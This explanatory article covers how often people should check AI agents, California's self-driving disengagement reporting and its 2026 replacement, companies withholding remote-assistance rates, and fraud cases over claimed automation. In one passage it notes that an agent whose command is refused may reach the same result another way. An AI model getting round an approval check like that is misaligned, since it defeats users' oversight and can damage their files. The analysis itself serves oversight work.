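Approving a purchase is a single decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps, each building on the last. Frequent checks take time, but a late check can leave a lot of work to redo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model to find which checks minimise this total time. They first watched eight people use existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and editing an image. Most checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, read through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there.

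The model turns this behaviour into four assumptions:

- Every result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user has to read the steps in order to find an error.
- One error makes all later steps wrong until someone fixes it.
- When the user confirms a step, everything before it is correct.

Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected extra time from there to the end of the task is

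T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)].

The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j where the first error could be. V(j) is the expected extra time after step j if all later checks are in the best places. The formula includes the time for one check, the expected extra time after step j if there has been no error, and the time for repair if there has been one.

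In a simulation of image editing, Zhou and colleagues assume that a check takes 10 seconds, reading a step takes 3 seconds and redoing a step takes 10 seconds. With these timings, if an agent goes wrong at step 3 of a 12-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo ten steps. If the user also checks after step 6, the agent redoes only four, which saves 60 seconds of rework but adds a 10-second check.

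An algorithm finds the best schedule of checks by working backwards from the finished task, which the user always checks. For each earlier step in turn, it finds the best next check, until it reaches the beginning. If the user finds an error, the agent returns to the last correct step and follows the schedule from there, or recalculates it if the plan has changed.

The number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In a simulated 16-step task, the model schedules a check after almost every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, if the agent gets 99% right. It also schedules more checks around steps where errors are especially likely.

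### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent whose speed and errors they controlled. Everyone did shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks under two conditions, one with the model's intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 seconds to 228.9, or by 13.5%. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for the game. With intermediate checks, people finished about 29% faster when the error came early and took 4.5% longer when it came late. The checks made little difference when the error came in the middle. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred one check at the end and two had no preference.

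The time saving was measured only on tasks that contained an error, because the comparison excluded each participant's one error-free task. When a task has no error, extra checks only add time. If they took 20 seconds per task, for example, the average saving would disappear once fewer than about 36% of tasks contained an error. The model would schedule fewer checks for an agent that reliable, but the experiment didn't test one. The experiment also didn't compare the model's schedule with evenly spaced checks, so most of the benefit might come from checking during the task at all, rather than from the model's timing.

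### A rule borrowed from computer failures

Engineers faced a similar problem long before AI agents. A computer running a long calculation can save its progress at checkpoints, so that after a crash it loses only the work since the last one. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simplified derivation of a rule from 1974:

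interval ≈ √(2 × cost of a check × mean time between errors).

Let T be the interval between checks, C the time a check takes and μ the mean time between errors. Checks use a fraction C/T of the time. On average, an error occurs halfway through an interval and wastes about T/2 of work, so errors use a fraction T/(2μ). As *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains, the total time lost is lowest when the two fractions are equal, which gives T = √(2Cμ).

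If a check takes one minute and the agent makes an error every 50 minutes, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 50), or ten minutes. Checks and repeated work then each take up 10% of the time. Checking every five minutes would raise the total from 20% to 25%, and checking every 25 minutes would raise it to 29%. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs half as many checks.

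With the image-editing timings, an agent that gets 91% of its steps right makes an error about every 111 seconds. Under the checkpoint rule, it should be checked every 47 seconds, or about every five steps. For a long task of identical steps, Zhou and colleagues' model gives a check about every four steps, because it also includes the time spent finding the error. Checking every three or five steps instead would add only about 3% to the time lost, so the exact interval hardly matters here.

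### Where the assumptions fail

Both methods need the error rate, which developers may not know. In the purchase example, if the chance of an error is 0.1% instead of 1%, the break-even losses rise from $123 to about $1,225 and from $19 to about $185. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from benchmarks and updating it after each success or failure. But an error that the user misses counts as a success, the same problem as with the models trained on CowCorpus. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right and its user notices half of the errors. The estimated success rate will settle at 95%, and the checkpoint rule will lengthen the interval between checks by about 40%, so the agent will ask for checks less often because its user missed errors.

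People also disagree about what counts as an error. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, some participants weren't sure whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake. For DelegationBench, three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act in 156 scenarios. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.543 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

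Users can miss errors even when they check. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of its 290 reports to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Refusing a command may not protect the files either, because the agent can try another way to do the same thing.

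The checkpoint rule has to change if a check can miss an error. If each check catches an error with probability d, catching it takes an average of 1/d checks, and the best interval becomes √(Cμ / (1/d − 1/2)). If the user in the earlier example catches half the errors at each check, the interval falls from ten minutes to just under six. The formula therefore implies that a careless checker should check more often, but more frequent prompts may make that person even more careless. Whether the extra checks help overall depends on how quickly attention declines, which the formula doesn't include.

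Finally, Zhou and colleagues' model counts only time, so it gives an email sent to the wrong person the same weight as a badly cropped photo if both take a minute to redo. Some losses, such as a leaked medical record or an injury in a road crash, are hard to express in dollars, and the person who suffers the loss may not be the one who saves ten seconds by skipping the check.

The inequality is also hard to apply to very rare disasters. A one-in-a-million chance of permanently losing $1 million has an expected cost of $1. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a question is worth 13.6 cents, so the agent should ask. If the chance is one in two million, the question is worth 6.8 cents and the agent shouldn't ask. Distinguishing between these two probabilities would take millions of observed actions, and most people would gladly spend ten seconds on the question in either case. Zhou and colleagues suggest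 that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. A rule such as "always ask before sending money to someone new" doesn't require an estimate of p, but it works only if the user reads the request.

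## Official filings: California's count of disengagements by self-driving cars

Developers of AI agents choose which intervention figures to publish and how to define them. By contrast, from September 2014 California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how far the cars had driven and how often they had left autonomous mode because of a failure or a safety concern. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026 because it had decided that the count was a poor measure of safety.

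### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as autonomous mode switching off because the technology detected a failure, or the test driver taking control because safe operation required it immediately. For cars without a driver, it meant switching off the technology because the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

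Each annual report covered December through November. For each disengagement, companies had to describe the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. They also had to list the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month, so anyone could calculate the rate of disengagements per mile. A company that didn't file could lose its permission to test. The Robot Report, a trade publication, noted that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was suspending one company's permit because it had submitted no report for 2023.

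Companies didn't have to report driving on private roads, in other states or in simulation, or tests of simpler systems that need constant human supervision. Most importantly, they didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, the state approval a company needs to run a commercial service. The count therefore covered only cars that companies were still testing.

### The last annual figures

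Companies drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Three companies drove about half of those miles. Their figures appear in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally of the state's data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the mileage and the disengagement counts.

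| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The Wilson interval doesn't suit these figures, because a mile isn't a trial with only two possible outcomes. Suppose instead that disengagements happen independently and at a constant rate per mile. The number in a year then follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ. The upper limit for Zoox is the λ at which 20 or fewer disengagements would have only a 2.5% chance:

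Σ e^(−λ) λⁱ / i! = 0.025, summing from i = 0 to 20.

This gives an upper limit of λ = 30.9. The lower limit is 12.2, the λ at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of 20 or more disengagements. Dividing Zoox's mileage by these limits gives about 39,000 and 99,000 miles per disengagement. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one software bug can cause several disengagements in the same week.

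Even so, the gap between Zoox and Waymo is too large to be chance, though it could reflect a difference in reporting. At Waymo's rate, Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements, 43 more than it reported. Zoox's staff could have produced the whole gap by leaving out one takeover every 28,000 miles because they judged it unnecessary. Nothing suggests that they did, but the totals don't rule it out.

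Consumer Watchdog's headline also misreads the average when it claims that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention". Nuro averaged 646 miles between disengagements, which includes many longer stretches. If disengagements were independent, about a third of the stretches would be longer than 700 miles.

Nuro's average fell sharply from 2,044 miles the year before. Its cars may have got worse, or the company may have started testing something harder, but which of these happened can't be determined from the rate alone.

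### Why the rates weren't comparable

The DMV warned in its announcement that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason is that the rule left a lot to each company's judgement. To decide whether safety required a driver to take over, a company had to estimate what the car would have done otherwise.

In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), the self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton explains that companies train safety drivers to disengage whenever they feel at all uncomfortable. Waymo then replayed the situation in a simulator to see what would have happened. The driver might have prevented a crash, or the car might have briefly left its lane with nobody nearby, but often the car would have been fine. Templeton also observes that teams reported different things. If two companies each had 100 takeovers, and one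 reported them all while the other reported only the ten found necessary in simulation, their published rates would differ tenfold.

This made cautious testing look worse. A company could improve its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous. Cautious software could also worsen the rate, because engineers may have the car hand over control at any internal warning during a test, even though a finished product would usually deal with the problem itself.

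The reported rate also depended on where a company tested. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 50,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and every 5,000 miles downtown. A company that drives 90% of its test miles in the suburbs and the rest downtown will report about 26,000 miles per disengagement. A company that tests the same car but drives 90% of its miles downtown will report about 5,500.

Suppose the first company gets a deployment permit for the suburbs. Its suburban miles are no longer counted, so its figure drops to 5,000, based only on the downtown tests, although the car hasn't changed. A successful company could therefore seem to be getting worse. The mix of companies and driving probably changed as well, since statewide mileage fell from over 9 million to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to SCVNews, and then rose above 9 million again.

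The deployment exemption affected Waymo most. According to its safety page, the company had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. That total covers several years and includes places outside California, so it isn't directly comparable to one year of test miles. But it shows how much of Waymo's driving lay outside the 3.3 million miles behind its disengagement rate.

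Including those miles wouldn't have been enough, because a disengagement means little in a car with nobody at the wheel. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) points out that a driverless car can get stuck in the road while its driving system stays engaged. The car may then need advice from a remote assistant, or someone may have to collect it, but nobody has switched to manual driving in the usual sense.

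### How California changed its mind

Before it decided to abolish the count, the DMV proposed in April 2025 to make the reports monthly and give companies standard categories. Companies would have had to report takeovers even if a simulation later showed them to be unnecessary. Only planned disengagements, and those at the edge of the area where the car was designed to operate, would have been exempt. These changes would have removed much of the companies' discretion in reporting, but they wouldn't have made downtown and suburban driving comparable.

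Industry commenters objected that companies would have to spend time reporting routine events unrelated to safety, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied the revised proposal of December 2025. They asked for reports of system failures instead, and the DMV agreed. The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because drivers often disengaged for routine or precautionary reasons. This is a fair criticism of the published rates, but the document describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode. The rule's text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required, so routine disengagements should already have been exempt. The old rule's main weakness was that companies decided which takeovers were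 necessary, and the 2025 proposal would largely have fixed that.

### What companies report now

The new measures depend on the type of permit. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the schedule:

| Measure | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | – | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
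| Immobilised vehicles | – | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that don't |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within 5 days, with updates and a monthly report | Same | Same |
| Police notices | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Same | Same |

Crash reporting began immediately, followed by police notices on 1 July 2026 and the other monthly reports on 26 August. The schedule may not last. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the Teamsters union in California has promised to challenge the rules in court, and that state and federal politicians want to overturn them.

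**System failures** are the direct replacement for disengagements. Companies report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevented the system from driving reliably. They must give the time and location and explain the cause in plain language. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), didn't necessarily oppose the change but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps worse than the old one. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path while its sensors and software are running normally, it isn't obvious whether anything has malfunctioned. The company is the first to decide whether such a case counts as a system failure, much as it was with disengagements.

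An **immobilisation** occurs when a driverless car can't continue and someone has to move it. The DMV began receiving reports of cars stopped in the road in 2021 and 2022, as driverless testing expanded. A remote assistant can often get the car moving again, but sometimes the company has to retrieve it. The reports include how the car was moved and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, which a count of disengagements would not show.

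SFMTA warned that under the definition in the December draft, a car that waits half an hour for a remote assistant might not count as unable to continue, even though it has blocked the street the whole time. The agency also reported that companies had taken as long as 90 minutes to send someone to a stranded car.

**Hard braking** has the most precise definition. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Slowing at 5 metres per second squared for half a second removes only 2.5 metres per second, so the car has to brake harder or longer to qualify. The DMV based its original threshold on studies of human drivers, whose hard braking can help predict crashes. One study found that a threshold of 0.47g, or about 4.6 metres per second squared, best identified problem drivers.

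Counting hard braking avoids the main problem with disengagements, because companies don't have to judge whether the braking was necessary. But the count is harder to interpret because, as SFMTA observes, a car may brake hard after responding well to a child running into the road or because it had been driving too fast. Companies have to report what the car was braking for, which helps a little.

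The final rule also applies only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. The DMV wanted to avoid reports of harmless braking and focus on roads where sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision. But SFMTA says that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from freeways, although more automated driving had taken place there than anywhere else in California. The measure therefore largely leaves out the city's pedestrians, who can die when hit at lower speeds, and it also excludes all deployed cars.

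Companies now have to report **miles travelled** for deployed cars as well, which makes it possible to calculate crashes or immobilisations per mile for services that the old count left out. SFMTA had asked for mileage by county and large city, but the DMV requires only a statewide figure, so a company that expands from suburbs into city centres could still look as though its cars have got worse.

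**Crashes** are the closest of the six to the harm that people care about. Companies send the state the same reports they must already file with the federal road safety regulator, and California will keep the requirement if the federal one ends. Crashes are harder to explain away than takeovers, but they are rarer, so learning anything from them takes many more miles of driving.

**Police notices** let officers report a traffic violation by a car that has no driver to fine. The company has to pass the notice to the DMV. Unlike the other measures, this one starts with someone outside the company. The number of notices will depend on how many officers are watching and how much work the form takes. SFMTA warned that the form relied too much on written description and might require officers to return to the station to complete it. It also wanted companies to report tickets from speed cameras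 and other automatic systems, which don't need an officer to fill out a form.

### The case for keeping the old count

Claims Journal (2020) described the annual filings as the only standardised public measure of self-driving technology in the United States, but noted that the companies questioned their value. The claim that the filings are the only such measure is weaker now, because federal crash reporting began in 2021. But crash reports don't cover the many times a test driver prevented a crash.

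In 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International quoted Consumer Watchdog as saying that disengagement and crash reports gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology". The group wanted public reporting to continue once companies deployed their cars. A later bill in the California Legislature, *CA AB3061*, would have required disengagement reports during both testing and deployment.

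The count was also better for tracking one company over time than for ranking several. The Robot Report found that in an early set of filings, Zoox had a disengagement every 160 miles, while Mercedes had one almost every mile. Zoox's last filing showed about 380 times as many miles per disengagement as its early one. Changes in routes and reporting habits could explain some of that improvement, but are unlikely to explain most of it. Ending the count cuts off a record of more than ten years, which the new system-failure reports can't continue because they measure something else.

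More seriously, some dangerous errors may go unreported under the new rules. Suppose a test car on a 25-mile-per-hour street fails to slow for a pedestrian because it has misjudged where she is going, and the driver takes over in time. The company had to report this under the old rule but may not have to under the new ones, because there was no crash, the street is too slow for the hard-braking rule, and the company can argue that nothing malfunctioned. A regulator would want to know about such an event before allowing the car to drive without anyone in it.

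In its 2025 proposal, the DMV planned to use disengagement reports to discuss problems with companies and to assess their applications for driverless testing. It could have kept the reports for those purposes and stopped people from treating the total as a score, perhaps by publishing takeovers grouped by cause. The companies were right that reporting every takeover monthly would have been a burden, but they had managed annual reports for years.

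### Which measures would work for software agents

Immobilisation is the easiest of the six to copy for AI agents. An agent's log can record that it stopped before finishing, how long it waited and what a person did to restart it. Developers would have to separate these stops from pauses to ask a useful question, such as whether prices include tax. A stuck car can block a fire engine, while an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database could leave thousands of people unable to log in.

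For software agents, a workable equivalent of crash reports would be reports of confirmed harm, such as permanently deleted data or money sent to the wrong person. A regulator would need to set a minimum loss so that developers didn't have to report trivial errors, such as a misnamed file. The bigger difficulty is that harm from software is easier to miss. A crash leaves a damaged car and usually a witness, but a shop might sell forty products at wrongly rounded prices for weeks before anyone noticed.

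Developers of software agents can easily count tool calls, turns and sessions, but none of these is a fixed unit like a mile. Publishing all three counts, with definitions, would at least stop a developer from using only the one that makes its intervention rate look lowest.

Hard braking is harder to translate to software agents. The nearest equivalent is probably a call that an automated reviewer blocks, or an action that the agent quickly undoes. California applies the same braking threshold to every car, whereas each developer chooses how strict its reviewer is. For example, without its second stage, Anthropic's reviewer would raise about twenty times as many false alarms about the same agent. The number of blocks might show a trend within one product, as long as the reviewer stayed the same.

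System failures would be a poor basis for counting interventions with AI agents. A developer could count crashed browsers and lost connections, but an agent may delete the wrong folder while working as built. Few of the corrections users make when they interrupt Claude Code would count as responses to a malfunction. Under California's definition, a developer could report almost no interventions even if users intervened often.

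There is no real counterpart to police notices yet for AI agents that operate software. An officer who sees a car run a red light can tell which company owns it, but a website owner sees only a series of requests that may look like an ordinary customer's. For outsiders to report agents in the same way, agents would have to identify themselves to the sites they visit, and someone other than the developer would have to collect the complaints.

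## Company disclosures: remote helpers and claimed automation rates

None of the measures on California's new schedule counts how often a driverless car gets advice from a person elsewhere, which the industry calls remote assistance. The new rules set licensing and training standards for remote assistants, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, but only the companies know how often their cars need assistance.

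Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The car's software sends a request for information, a staff member answers it, and the software can use or reject the answer. The software keeps driving throughout, and nobody interrupts it or takes over. The nearest equivalent among AI agents is an agent-initiated stop, although the car doesn't always stop.

### Seven companies, no rate

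On 3 February 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. One question was how often remote sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them change the car's driving plan. This was a good question because it suggested a denominator and distinguished the sessions that changed the plan from the total.

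All seven companies replied by late March, and Markey's staff sent follow-up questions. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, gave one of the shorter answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. The seven letters dealt with the question as follows:

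| Company | Response on how often staff assist |
|---|---|
| Aurora | It varies, and operational details are commercially sensitive |
| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, companies don't measure it in a standard way, and it is confidential |
| Motional | Gave a breakdown of requests by type, but no rate |
| Nuro | Details could create security or privacy risks or reveal proprietary information |
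| Tesla | Skipped the question, and said some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Waymo | Requests per mile have fallen, but the figures are trade secrets |
| Zoox | Staff help only when the car asks; no rate given |

Companies can publish their rates of remote assistance without a standard definition by including the definitions they used. May Mobility has the best argument against publishing, which is that the rates would be no easier to compare than California's disengagement rates were. But it disclosed its typical network delay, for which there is no federal standard either.

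Waymo's reasons for withholding the data are harder to reconcile. In its letter, Waymo says the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of its driving system, but also that disclosing the data would give competitors "deep insights" into its engineering progress. The first reason has some merit, because Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers. However, Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions that changed the car's plan, which would have excluded those requests.

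In the same letter, Waymo claims that software improvements have "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile. It gives neither a starting value nor a current one, so the size of the reduction is unknown. The total number of requests may still have grown. For example, if the rate halved while mileage tripled, staff would receive 50% more requests.

Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but these percentages don't show whether interactions have become less frequent overall. Suppose there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed the same, obstacles would now account for fewer than one, and the total would have fallen by 89%. If the 90 stayed the same, the total would have risen to 1,500. The first case is much more plausible,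 since Motional says that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles.

A single rate also wouldn't show what the staff are allowed to do. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but said it had never used the tool outside training. The other five companies said their staff can't drive the cars remotely.

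Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, and says he is working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. By July, NHTSA had begun updating its self-driving vehicle guidance for the first time since 2017. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists remote assistance among the topics, but new guidance wouldn't necessarily require companies to publish a rate.

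### What Waymo's staffing can reveal

Waymo disclosed that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time. Each week, its 3,000 cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides.

A week has 10,080 minutes, so 70 people on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of staff time. If each person handles one request at a time,

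miles per session = (weekly miles × minutes per session) / (705,600 × share of time busy).

With one-minute sessions and staff who are always busy, this gives 4,000,000 / 705,600, or one session every 5.7 miles. If they are busy only 10% of the time, it gives one every 57 miles. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Share of time staff are busy | 10-second sessions | 1-minute sessions | 5-minute sessions |
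|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | One per 0.9 miles | One per 5.7 miles | One per 28 miles |
| 30% | One per 3.1 miles | One per 19 miles | One per 94 miles |
| 10% | One per 9.4 miles | One per 57 miles | One per 283 miles |

The true rate is unknown and could lie outside the table's range. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts "only seconds", which makes the left-hand column more relevant than it might seem. The calculation also omits requests that the car resolves before anyone spends time on them. On the other hand, the 70 include a response team for collisions and towing, so not all of them are available for ordinary requests. Waymo must also staff for busy periods, which leaves some workers idle at quieter times.

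The staffing figures are more useful for estimating the maximum human attention the cars can get. Seventy people can provide at most 10.6 seconds per mile, or about 1 minute 46 seconds per ride. A car averaging 20 miles per hour takes three minutes to cover a mile, so staff could be attending to it for no more than about 6% of its driving time. This is good evidence against the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars remotely. But it is a poor measure of how much the cars depend on that help, because a two-second answer can decide whether a car goes or waits.

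The ratio of cars to staff, about 43 to one, is less useful because it counts parked cars as well as moving ones. A company could improve it by buying cars it hardly used.

### Cruise's rate in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, disclosed a rate only after a newspaper had reported one. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise had stopped its driverless service, the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles, citing two people familiar with the company's operations. Nexa (2023), a mailing list, reproduced the passage.

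Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied on the forum Hacker News that cars in complex urban areas received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, as quoted in Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles*. He said the newspaper's figure measured how often the cars started a remote assistance session, and that many sessions ended before a person had looked at anything, while many others were quick requests for confirmation. A spokesperson then confirmed that a car started a session roughly every four to five miles, according to Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023).

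"Every four to five miles" and "2% to 4% of the time" can describe the same car's need for remote help, although the first sounds much more frequent. At an average of 12 miles per hour, the car takes 20 to 25 minutes to drive four to five miles. Between 2% and 4% of that time is 24 to 60 seconds, which is a believable length for a remote help session.

The staffing figures had a similar problem. The New York Times counted 1.5 workers per vehicle. Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. The first ratio is 22 to 30 times the second, probably because it covers the whole operations staff. The first may also include everyone employed, while the second includes only those on duty.

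Waymo's staffing of 70 people for 3,000 cars doesn't rule out a rate of remote help as high as Cruise's. A session every 4.5 miles would mean about 890,000 sessions a week, which 70 people could handle if the average session lasted no more than 48 seconds. With ten-second sessions, they would be busy only about a fifth of the time. Nothing in Waymo's disclosures suggests that its cars request help that often, but the staffing ratio doesn't prove that requests are rare.

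### When the remote helper is wrong

Remote advice can also make a car drive worse. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

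The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody crashed. The NTSB is still investigating and hasn't determined the probable cause.

Markey's report uses the case to question the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are most convincing when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. For example, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. In Austin, the car asked about something it was unsure of, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

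The report also discusses whether the staff member had a US driving licence and whether the network connection was too slow. Waymo employs remote staff in the Philippines who hold local licences, but the NTSB says this one was in Michigan. A typical network delay doesn't explain the mistake either, because Waymo gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and the bus displayed its signals throughout the encounter. The staff member seems more likely to have misread the scene or the question, though the NTSB may find another explanation.

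This would count as one short remote assistance session that got the car moving again. It wouldn't count as a disengagement, because the software never stopped driving. Less assistance would have been safer in this case, provided the car had stayed where it was. To find such mistakes, a company would have to review a sample of its staff's answers, including those that caused no complaint.

### Software sold as automatic

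The self-driving companies did not disclose their intervention rates. In two US cases from 2025, authorities said a company had misled investors about how much its software did without people.

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete a purchase on a retailer's website with a single tap. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged its founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege he told investors that the app's AI made purchases without human intervention, except in unusual cases where it failed. This implied an automation rate close to 100%. According to the indictment, the actual rate was effectively 0%, and workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. Prosecutors say he raised more than $40 million from investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a parallel civil case.

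An indictment doesn't establish that its accusations are true. Automation rates can also differ widely without fraud, depending on what is counted. If software does nine of the ten steps in every purchase and a person does the tenth, the automation rate is 90% when measured by steps but 0% when measured by purchases. Prosecutors allege something different happened at Nate, but the example shows why an investor should ask what a reported rate measures.

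Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice, which used speech recognition to take drive-through orders. In January 2025, the SEC issued an order finding that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, when the vast majority of orders required human intervention. The SEC also found that Presto had failed to disclose that another company owned and operated the technology in the first version it deployed. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop violating the securities laws but imposed no fine.

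A product like this can save the restaurant's staff a lot of work while still depending on remote workers. Suppose that staff step in on four of every 100 orders and remote workers correct another 70. Then 96 orders need no help from the staff, but only 26 need no help from anyone. A seller could truthfully quote the 96% to a restaurant that wanted to know how much work the product would save its staff, but quoting it to investors as the automation rate would mislead them, because somebody has to pay the remote workers.

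Both cases are about what investors were told. Neither shows that human involvement made the product less safe, and a customer may well prefer to have a person check the order. But the workers do affect the product's cost and the customer's privacy, and any estimate of what the software could do alone has to account for their help.

### What a checkable disclosure would have to state

A useful disclosure would begin by defining the event. "Intervention" can mean anything from a request that nobody answered to a person driving the car. Suppose a robotaxi company's cars drive 10,000 miles without anyone on board to take the wheel:

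| Event | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| The car sent a request | 1,000 | 10 |
| A person answered it | 200 | 50 |
| The answer changed the car's plan | 50 | 200 |
| A person drove the car remotely | 1 | 10,000 |

All four figures are correct, and the company should publish all of them. The third is probably the most informative about how much the staff contribute, but it can leave out an important answer, because a person who tells a car to keep waiting when it already plans to wait doesn't change the plan.

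Markey's letter cites a 2021 Reuters report that an anonymous former Waymo remote operator had to "disengage" the driving system about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The letter calls the discrepancy unexplained. The worker may have been using the word for any time he helped a car, which is much broader than California's definition.

The denominator needs as much care. For a robotaxi, it should be miles driven without a safety driver, because a company could otherwise lower its rate of remote help by including miles on which a person in the car dealt with the problems. For a shopping agent, it should be every purchase the agent attempted. If software completes 60 of 100 purchases alone, workers complete 20 and the other 20 fail, the automation rate is 60% of attempts but 75% of completed purchases. Excluding failures would let a company raise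 its rate by abandoning difficult orders.

The company would also have to break the rate down by type of task, because a change in the overall rate might reflect only a change in the mix of easy and hard work. Waymo already records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, so it could report city centres and suburbs separately. A shopping agent's developer could report familiar shops separately from new ones, and repeat orders separately from vague requests such as "find my sister a present".

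A company should report the total hours of human work per 1,000 tasks as well as the number of interventions, because it can hide labour by leaving some workers out of its definition of an intervention. The total should include work by contractors and by people who correct the result later. Those hours appear in payroll records and suppliers' invoices, which are harder to redefine. Suppose a shopping company claims to automate 95% of 10,000 monthly purchases, and a person takes three minutes to make one by hand. The remaining 5% would need 25 hours of work. If the company pays for 500 hours, its workers have had time to make every purchase themselves. That wouldn't prove fraud, since the workers might also be answering customers' questions, but the company would need to explain the extra hours.

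Finally, someone independent has to check the records. Waymo has shown that an outside audit of remote assistance is feasible. In 2025, the testing and certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's centres, reviewed the training and operations, and checked that staff were advising the cars and not driving them. As Waymo describes it, the audit didn't verify how often the cars request help. An auditor with that access could presumably also check the number of requests and publish a rate without releasing the detailed logs that Waymo wants to keep from competitors.

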